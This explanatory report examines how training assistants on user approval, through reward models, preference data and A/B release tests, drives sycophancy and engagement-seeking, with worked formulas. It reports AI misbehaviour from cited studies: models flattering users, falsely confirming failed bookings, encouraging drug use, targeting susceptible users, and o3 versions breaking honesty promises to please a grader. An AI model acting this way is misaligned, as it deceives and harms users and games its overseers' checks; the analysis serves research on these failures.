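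The team started from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B and made 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. To select data, the team first filtered out conversations that raised privacy or safety problems, then used clustering to remove near-duplicates, and finally adjusted the mix. At least 10% of the samples had to be opening turns, and no more than 3% could come from any one character. The team also balanced languages, users' aims and conversation lengths, and it balanced lengths partly for "power user retention". The rule on opening turns should reduce survivorship bias a little, because users who soon left had opening turns too. The paper lists no similar cap on samples from any one user.

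Annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor responses. Their rankings trained the main reward model. Rejection sampling then turned user traffic into training examples:

1. Take a prompt from recent traffic and choose the candidate model best suited to it.
2. Generate k responses with that model.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
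4. Keep the best response if its score reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise discard the prompt.

The chat model learned to imitate the kept responses through ordinary fine-tuning. To rank the candidates, the team also used p(continue), a model's estimate of the chance that the user will send another message within ten minutes, and a prediction of thumbs-up reactions. They kept both signals out of reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit. For example, users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Reinforcement learning did maximise the score based on annotators' rankings, so imitation of selected data was only part of the pressure towards engagement.

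Some selection rules had effects that were hard to predict from the rules themselves. To train on the model's weak points, the team picked the prompts with the lowest average scores. This over-represented role-play and romantic conversations by a factor of four, because longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality. The team then switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. The training conversations also increased emoji use. Even after the team hid emoji from the reward model, the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in those conversations.

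Meta tested each new version for seven days on randomly chosen users. It measured breadth, or how regularly people used the characters that week, and depth, or how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on the previous one, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gain came from new features such as image generation.

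Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, compared with the usual 50–65%, but in only 43.7% on internal test conversations. With real users, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to raise its reward score in ways that people did not like, including using many more emoji. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. This safeguard protects engagement, so a version that raised engagement in ways that harmed users could easily pass it.

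From the first version to the last, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The share containing emoji more than tripled, even after the team had reduced it. Other changes look like plain improvements, as preachy responses fell from about 25% to under 18% and needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%.

Version 7 scored lower than Llama 3.1 70B on standard tests of general knowledge (79.5% against 83.6% on MMLU), hard mathematics (50.5% against 68.0% on MATH) and programming (66.6% against 86.0% on MBPP). Specialising the model for social chat caused these losses. The public's conversations could not have caused them, because this version predates the public launch.

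### Side effects of selecting for one quality

Selecting training text that an audience likes can also introduce falsehoods. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers, who chose between two versions of each text. The models were then trained on the winning versions, again with a plain imitation loss. GPT-4o checked the texts against the original product descriptions, biographies and news articles.

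| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | False or misleading texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The link between falsehood and success is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without selling any better, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The paper also compares the trained models with ones that had not been fine-tuned, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the audience's choices.

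In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of selecting training data for each of 15 qualities, including empathy, honesty, creativity and engagement. They defined engagement as a trait of the text, such as an attempt to draw the reader in, and annotators often confused it with curiosity. The researchers combined four public sets of preference data and, for each quality, kept the pairs in which exactly one response showed it. They labelled that response as preferred, even if the original annotators had chosen the other one. They then trained eight open models on each subset with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response without a separate reward model.

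Selecting training data for one quality often strengthened related ones, so models trained for creativity also talked about innovation. Whatever quality they were trained for, the models used more empathetic language and told users more often that their feelings or views were valid. Models trained for empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more harmful requests, while those trained for creativity refused fewer than even the models trained for deception or violence. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed, so a team that checked only those benchmarks would have missed these changes in behavior.

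Engagement itself was hard to instil. It appeared in about 2% of responses at the standard drift penalty and 12% at the lowest.

Data selection may not account for all of the side effects. In the tests of refusals and human-like language, the models also had a system prompt that asked for the chosen quality, and in models that were already instruction-trained, the prompt had most of the effect. The instruction-trained Mistral model expressed the chosen quality in 2.8% of its responses at the outset, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. Models with no earlier instruction training responded much more to the data and hardly at all to the prompt alone. Selection may therefore matter most early in training, before a model's behavior is settled.

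## How reward models turn user approval into behaviour

A reward model gives a flattering answer a numerical score, whereas a team that filters conversations never has to specify how much such an answer is worth. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers. If the score includes users' approval, the training also rewards whatever tends to win approval, including flattery.

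### From comparisons to a score

Preference data records which of two responses someone liked better, but not by how much. To turn these choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

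P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 0.5 gives 62% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is a neural network that learns r by minimising the following loss, averaged over all the recorded comparisons:

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the response the person chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

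Suppose people shown two equally accurate answers pick the more flattering one 62% of the time. With enough data, the reward model will score the more flattering answer about 0.5 higher. This difference will be the same whether people enjoyed the compliment, mistook it for expertise or found the answer friendlier, because the data contains only their choices.

A thumbs-up or a heart has no second response to compare with. For these signals, developers can train a classifier that estimates the probability p of the signal. Its loss is −log p when the user gave the signal and −log(1 − p) when the user did not. They can then combine several scores in a weighted sum:

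r(x, y) = w₁ · r_annotators(x, y) + w₂ · r_safety(x, y) + w₃ · r_users(x, y)

Like the score that ranks posts in a feed, this score depends on weights that someone has to choose. A feed's score determines what a person sees today, but training on this one changes the assistant itself.

### From a score to a habit

The training objective, average reward minus β times the drift from π_ref, has an exact solution:

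π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how much a small difference in reward can change the probability of a response.

If an assistant flatters users in 20% of its answers, flattery has a reward advantage of 0.5, and β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 1.85, which means 65% of answers are now flattering. A mild preference among the people judging the answers, who picked flattery 62% of the time, has therefore more than tripled how often the assistant flatters. The share would reach only 40% with β at 0.5, but 97% with β at 0.1.

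The weights matter as much as β. Suppose that professional annotators slightly dislike flattery, so their reward model gives it an advantage of −0.1, while a model trained on users' reactions gives it +1.2. If the annotators' score has a weight of 1 and β stays at 0.25, the share of flattering answers depends on the weight of the user signal as follows:

| Weight of user signal | Total advantage of flattery | Share of flattering answers after training |
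|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 86% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 95% |

Without the user signal, training reduces flattery. A weight of just over 0.08 on that signal cancels the annotators' dislike of flattery, and any higher weight makes the assistant flatter more than it did before training. Raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 nearly doubles flattery, which an engineer who made the change to improve some other quality might not expect.

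The example treats all flattering answers as equally rewarding. In practice their scores vary, and because the formula is exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose that plain answers all score 0, 95% of flattering answers score −0.2, and the other 5% are especially charming and score 1.5. Flattering answers then average −0.115, below the 0 for plain answers. With β at 2, training slightly reduces the share of flattering answers, to 19%. With β at 0.25, the share rises to 84%, nearly all of it the charming kind, though a team that compared only average scores would have expected it to fall.

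### Why approval favours agreement

Researchers suspected that preference data encouraged sycophancy well before companies began training on user reactions at scale. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts the standard early evidence, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues of a preference dataset published by Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

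Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such a bias worse. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the share that agree before training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing and correcting responses. Training then changes the share that agree by

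p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model already corrects the user almost every time, so training does the most damage on questions where the model sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes corrects them.

The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. When the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the reward model favours agreement on average if the average log-odds of choosing it in these pairs is above zero. Agreement can be the more popular choice in most pairs without meeting this condition. Suppose people prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 5% of the time in the rest, where the error is obvious. The average log-odds is then about −0.11, so the reward model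 favours correction on average.

To test how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most of them. Stronger optimisation, which meant drawing more responses from a model and keeping the highest-scoring one, increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. However, the scored responses came from a model instructed to agree or correct, and an ordinary assistant might do either more subtly.

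Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person is more likely to believe the mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this. If they are right, a company that replaces paid annotators with its own users should expect a more sycophantic reward model, because users almost always judge answers to their own questions.

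The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with false beliefs. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the flattery example, it would be 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage. However, agreement is hard to detect because a response can endorse a mistake by omission. Training may also favour whatever forms of agreement the detector misses.

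Users' approval may be a worse guide to the quality of personal advice than to that of factual answers, because advice often has no correct answer to check it against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

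The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Half spoke with a model that affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others spoke with one that did not. The affirming model left people about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

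The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants in the live chats still rated the affirming model's answers 0.38 points higher for quality and their own likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher, after adjusting for their personality and attitudes to AI. If real users behave the same way, a reward model trained on ratings or return visits would learn to favour affirmation in conversations about conflicts.

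After a single conversation, participants said they would return, which is weaker evidence than a record of who did. People may also think less of an assistant a month after it talked them out of an apology. In the experiments with written scenarios, changing the tone from warm to machine-like or telling people that the advice came from a person made no significant difference to how convinced they were or whether they wanted to make amends. Removing emoji and exclamation marks would therefore probably not remove the effect on people's judgement.

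### User signals in commercial assistants

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is Meta's unusually frank account of training Meta AI, its general chatbot, on user approval. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart.

The team chose hearts as the signal partly because they are plentiful and clearly positive, and partly because they were associated with user retention. Retention therefore helped determine the training objective, although the objective contains no retention term. The team had compared users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active in the second week, adjusting for how much they used the chatbot on the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and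 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The link may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot are likely to give more hearts and to come back more.

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a classifier to predict hearts, using a million responses chosen so that 10% had them. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model, both trained on annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much each objective influenced training. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

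| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to only 28 more hearts in every 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Before the test, the annotator-trained model measured a loss of helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions.

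The goodbyes appeared because people often give a heart at the end of a chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, and the model learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. At the highest weight, it sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many closing questions as the baseline. In contrast, questions became more common when Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot's responses for getting a reply. Two signals that both look like user approval can therefore have opposite effects on the same behaviour, and a team has to know when people give a signal before it can predict how training on that signal will change the model.

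Training on the hearts also made the model's tone more cheerful, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The classifier was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it tended to give justified refusals low scores because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on the safety model to counteract it.

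OpenAI has used comparisons by its own users on a much larger scale, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). People who had worked on training told the reporters that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Inside the company, this was called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The article also reported on a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Low (2025) reproduces the article in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

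Early versions of GPT-4o that had a lot of this training did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. The difference is not very surprising, since LM Arena's visitors answer the same kind of question that had supplied the training data. The success led engineers to keep using the signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that relying too heavily on them could make the model unsafe. OpenAI also tracked the model's effect on daily users on internal dashboards, and one person who worked on it called the increase a "'wow' bump".

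A later Journal article, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved Too Much*, repeats the account of the head-to-head comparisons and adds that staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives the size of the increase or compares GPT-4o with a version trained without the signals. GPT-4o could also handle sound and images, which presumably attracted users too. The reporting is good evidence that OpenAI trained on its users' preferences and watched usage closely, but weaker evidence that this training increased usage.

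The Journal linked this reliance on user feedback to GPT-4o's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the April 2025 update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals. OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances such feedback with expert review. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, read the December memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. But the quoted parts of the memo only set the goal of a better model and give the top of LM Arena as an example of success.

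### When only some users reward bad behaviour

Most people would not thank an assistant for encouraging an addiction, but their feedback may not protect the few who would. The formula for the optimum applies separately to every context x, which can include what the assistant knows about the user.

The assistant in the earlier example flatters 20% of the time before training, with β at 0.25. If flattery had an advantage of 0.5 with 2% of users and a disadvantage of 0.5 with everyone else, the effect of training would depend on whether the assistant could tell the two groups apart. If it couldn't, training would cut flattery to about 3.5% for everyone. If it could, it would flatter the majority 3% of the time and the minority 65% of the time. Flattery averaged over all users would still fall from 20% to 4.5%, so a test on typical conversations would show a clear improvement.

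Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found this kind of targeting in an experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate the conversations. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs only examples labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped improving.

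The team began with users who all rewarded harmful behaviour in some way, and tried four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for things like drug use or violence, and the model learned to give it. It told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small dose of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea.
- Users asked the model to make bookings, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
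- Some users were undecided about a risky step, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. The simulation gave them a good experience if they took it, and the model learned to leave out the dangers.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model showed almost none of them outside the third setting. The team then made the therapy-style chats more realistic by having only some users reward harmful support. Notes in the model's memory described each user's character, such as gullible or independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to behave badly with them and normally with the rest. In one example, a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife sent the same message under both descriptions. The model helped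 him manage his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him that his family and staff were to blame when they described him as gullible.

The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, but it improved the model's results on public benchmarks. The score on one test of sycophancy fell from 0.14 for the original model to 0.06, and on a test of toxic language from 0.12 to 0.04. These scores alone would suggest that the model had become safer. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on these tests as the original.

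Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but no version of the filter worked best on every task. In the therapy-style and political chats, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples, although the filter caught most of the bad ones. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. This is harder for users to notice, because they eventually discover a false booking but may never suspect that they were talked out of going to a film festival.

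The result depends on simulated users instructed to reward these things, and on memory notes that made the susceptible users easy to spot. Real clues would usually be fainter, and in follow-up tests with subtler clues the model was somewhat worse at telling users apart. The experiment gives little indication of how common such behaviour is in commercial assistants. It does show that an assistant can learn to target users without its developer intending it, and that a well-meaning majority offers little protection once the assistant can recognise the others. Annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

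### Inferring what the grader wants

So far the assistant has only picked up habits that earned high scores, and these can spread only from behaviour that training rewarded. A more capable model may also learn that it is being scored, predict what the grader would approve of, and act to get that approval. It could then adopt behaviour that training never rewarded if it predicts that the grader would approve.

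*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect whether a model is aiming for a high score or aiming to help users. An ordinary test cannot distinguish these aims when helping earns the score, because both lead to the same behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, it is following the grader rather than the users.

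The documents had to contrast the two parties' tastes. When earlier versions described only one party's taste, models sometimes concluded that everyone else shared it, so the team couldn't tell whom the models were trying to please. The team tested the method on models it had trained to please a particular party, and in short coding tasks the method identified the right party each time.

It then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents left out the grader and set users, leadership and the law against one another, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

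The clearest result came from a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. If it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finished tasks, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Much of the late version's honesty thus depended on what it had learned the grader rewards.

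The reward in that run did not come from users' approval, and the tests covered coding style and honesty rather than engagement, so extending the result to commercial influence is an inference. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can reason about graders in coding tasks and still rely on simple habits in ordinary chat. But they also cite work from 2025 in which models adopted behaviours after learning from documents which said that reward models favour those behaviours. Public reporting on how companies judge their assistants is likely to end up in training data. A model that pursued its grader's approval, and had learned from such reporting that its developer tracks the number of daily users, could in principle try to bring people back even if no reward model ever scored return visits.

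Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This might eventually show whether an assistant's tendency to end replies with a question came from the reward for a particular signal or from a more general attempt to score well.

### The case for user feedback

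Companies still have good reason to pay attention to their users. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and they judge answers to problems that are not their own. Users know whether the code they asked for ran, or whether an answer was longer than they wanted. Han and colleagues argue that relying on annotators optimises for what researchers imagine people want. Meta's character chatbots offer some support for this. Their twelfth version did well with a reward model built on annotators' rankings, but then lost ground with real users.

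User feedback is also nearly free. At one heart per thousand messages, the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set correspond to about 100 million responses, far more than a company could pay people to read. Steady feedback lets developers notice new failures soon after they appear, including in languages and tasks that their guidelines overlook. The resulting models can also predict user approval. Across ten earlier versions of Meta AI, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

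Replacing users with paid annotators wouldn't remove the bias towards agreement, since Sharma and colleagues found it in paid annotators' judgements too. Users don't always reward the wrong thing, though. Meta's team found that responses that earned hearts were generally helpful, and that the conflict was mainly with safety. Pang and colleagues got fewer controversial responses when they selected for joyful replies from users.

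User feedback is much better at catching failures that users can see when they give it. A programmer whose code crashes will press thumbs-down straight away. Someone who has just received a false confirmation of a restaurant booking will be pleased, and would rate the assistant very differently after arriving at the restaurant. Return visits happen later and so catch more of these failures, which is a good argument for using them in place of instant reactions. But users may not recognise bad personal advice even then, and the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment said they were more likely to return to the model that gave it.

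Developers can also change how they combine the signals. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in hearts makes up for any loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness model rates a response highly, so that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would get no reward from them. That would probably have prevented Meta's unwanted farewells. It would do less to reduce flattery, because a helpfulness model also learns from people's judgements and may have learned some of the same bias towards agreement.

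## How release tests favour versions that bring users back

A/B tests add a further stage of selection after training, and they can favour retention even when the reward model does not.

### Release as selection

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka makes this argument in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*. Companies change their assistants constantly. Paleka counted five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025, and 92 changes to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Any change can alter behaviour unintentionally, so companies A/B test it and release it only if their metrics go up. Paleka argues that if the changes were random, this would be a form of evolution in which only the updates that improve retention survive.

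Paleka assumes that the metrics are mainly retention and engagement, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly connected to quarterly earnings. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists usage patterns among the measures the company compares in A/B tests, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' choices between two answers. In September 2025 OpenAI also bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, and appointed its founder as chief technology officer for applications.

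A more helpful model would pass such a test. Paleka warns that a model could also pass if it stopped correcting misconceptions, avoided saying "I don't know" in case the user tried a competitor, let people treat it as a friend, or recommended an upgrade when a rival offered the same feature free. Paleka also speculates that such habits could spread to other behaviour, so that a model that has learned to prolong sessions might teach less in each one.

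Paleka did not expect A/B tests to have played a major role in shaping models so far, because each test supplies only "a single bit of information per proposed update", a yes or a no, whereas reinforcement learning scores a very large number of responses. The Statsig purchase suggested that this might change. Even picking the best of ten versions supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. That is far too little to specify an elaborate new behaviour, but it is enough to select a version that already has one. How much the assistant changes therefore depends on how much the candidate versions differ.

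### How far one release shifts a trait

Suppose a company tests n versions that differ in some trait, such as how often they flatter, and releases the one with the highest return rate. Compared with picking a version at random, the expected change in the trait is

expected shift = ρ · eₙ · σ

where ρ is the correlation between the trait and the metric across the candidates, eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the trait's standard deviation among the candidates.

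The winner has the highest return rate of n candidates, which is, on average, eₙ standard deviations above the mean. A candidate one standard deviation above the mean on return rate is, on average, ρ standard deviations above the mean on the trait, so choosing the winner shifts the trait by an average of ρeₙ standard deviations. The value of eₙ grows slowly, from 0.56 for two candidates to 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

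With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.4, one release shifts the trait by 0.4 × 1.54, or about 0.6 standard deviations. If the candidates flatter in an average of 20% of their answers, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the released version will flatter in about 23%. This is a modest change, and any single release may go the other way by chance. But developers usually build the next candidates on the version they released. If the new candidates vary around that version as much as the first ones varied around their average, five releases would bring flattery to about 35% of answers.

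A release test can favour a more flattering version even if flattery isn't why users return. If users return for better memory, and the versions with better memory also happen to flatter more, a company that picks the version with the most returning users will get more flattery too.

Fewer candidates, a noisier metric or less variation all weaken the effect:

| Situation | ρ | eₙ | σ (points) | Expected shift (points) |
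|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates, exact metric | 0.40 | 1.54 | 5 | 3.1 |
| Three candidates | 0.40 | 0.85 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Noisy metric | 0.28 | 1.54 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Candidates vary half as much | 0.40 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| All three together | 0.28 | 0.85 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Measurement error lowers the correlation ρ. If V is the variance of the real differences in return rate and N is the variance of the measurement error, the error multiplies ρ by √(V/(V + N)). For the noisy metric in the table, N equals V, so ρ falls from 0.40 to 0.28.

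Retention can be very noisy. *SWIM* (2026) describes a seven-day test of a new ranking method on 5% of the traffic of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app whose main feed has more than 400 million daily users. The method raised time spent in the app by 0.351% (95% confidence interval 0.27% to 0.42%) and retention by 0.048% (0.01% to 0.09%). A test with a hundredth as many users would have intervals about ten times as wide, and could not have distinguished the retention gain from a loss. A company with a small test may therefore end up selecting for time spent or for ratings, which give a clear result within a week.

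The formula also covers the case Paleka describes, in which a company tests one update at a time and keeps it only if the metric rises. Each proposed update then shifts the trait by about 0.4 · ρ · σ on average, where σ is the size of a typical update's effect on the trait. With ρ at 0.4, sixty proposed updates in a year would shift the trait by almost ten times the effect of a typical update. In practice, many updates are so small that the test mostly measures noise, so the total would be much lower.

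This assumes that the trait and the metric follow a joint normal distribution, that the candidates are independent draws, and that the company always ships the top scorer. Real candidates often share most of their training data, which reduces σ. The relationship also may not be linear, for example if a little flattery brings people back and a lot drives them away. A company can reduce the shift by discarding the most sycophantic candidates before the A/B test, since this leaves less variation to select from. The correlation of 0.4 is illustrative. Estimating a real one would require trait scores and test results for many candidate versions, which companies rarely publish.

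Meta used release tests to choose training methods as well as models. Nie and colleagues, who developed Meta's character chatbots, explain that they could not train on engagement directly because it is not differentiable, meaning that there is no formula for how a small change in the model's weights would affect it. They therefore relied on reward models and A/B tests. They tested each new version and every promising change to the training recipe, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. In one test, a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO raised engagement breadth by 1.52% over the algorithm they had been using, so they adopted it for later versions.

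### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of a failed release decision. On Friday 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and by Monday it was withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The worked example of reward weights in the previous section shows how a small extra weight can have this effect.

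The new model did well in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Fortune pointed out during the rollback that flattering users was already against OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now says was wrong.

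Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report how the update affected return visits, which OpenAI's account does not mention. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them on the record that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

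Engineers made many versions of the April update to ChatGPT and narrowed them down to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that a version known internally as HH then stood out in the A/B test. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off, according to one of the team's members. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

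The two accounts agree on the main point, that good metrics outweighed the testers' doubts, but they seem to differ on what the testers warned about. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees, however, describe a channel devoted to sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

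It is also unclear how much the A/B test contributed. If the other finalists flattered less than HH, the test selected for flattery. If they had all been trained with the same new reward signal and flattered about equally, the test only failed to screen it out. With five finalists and a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives an expected shift of just under half a standard deviation. So unless the finalists differed a great deal, most of a change that users noticed at once must have come from training.

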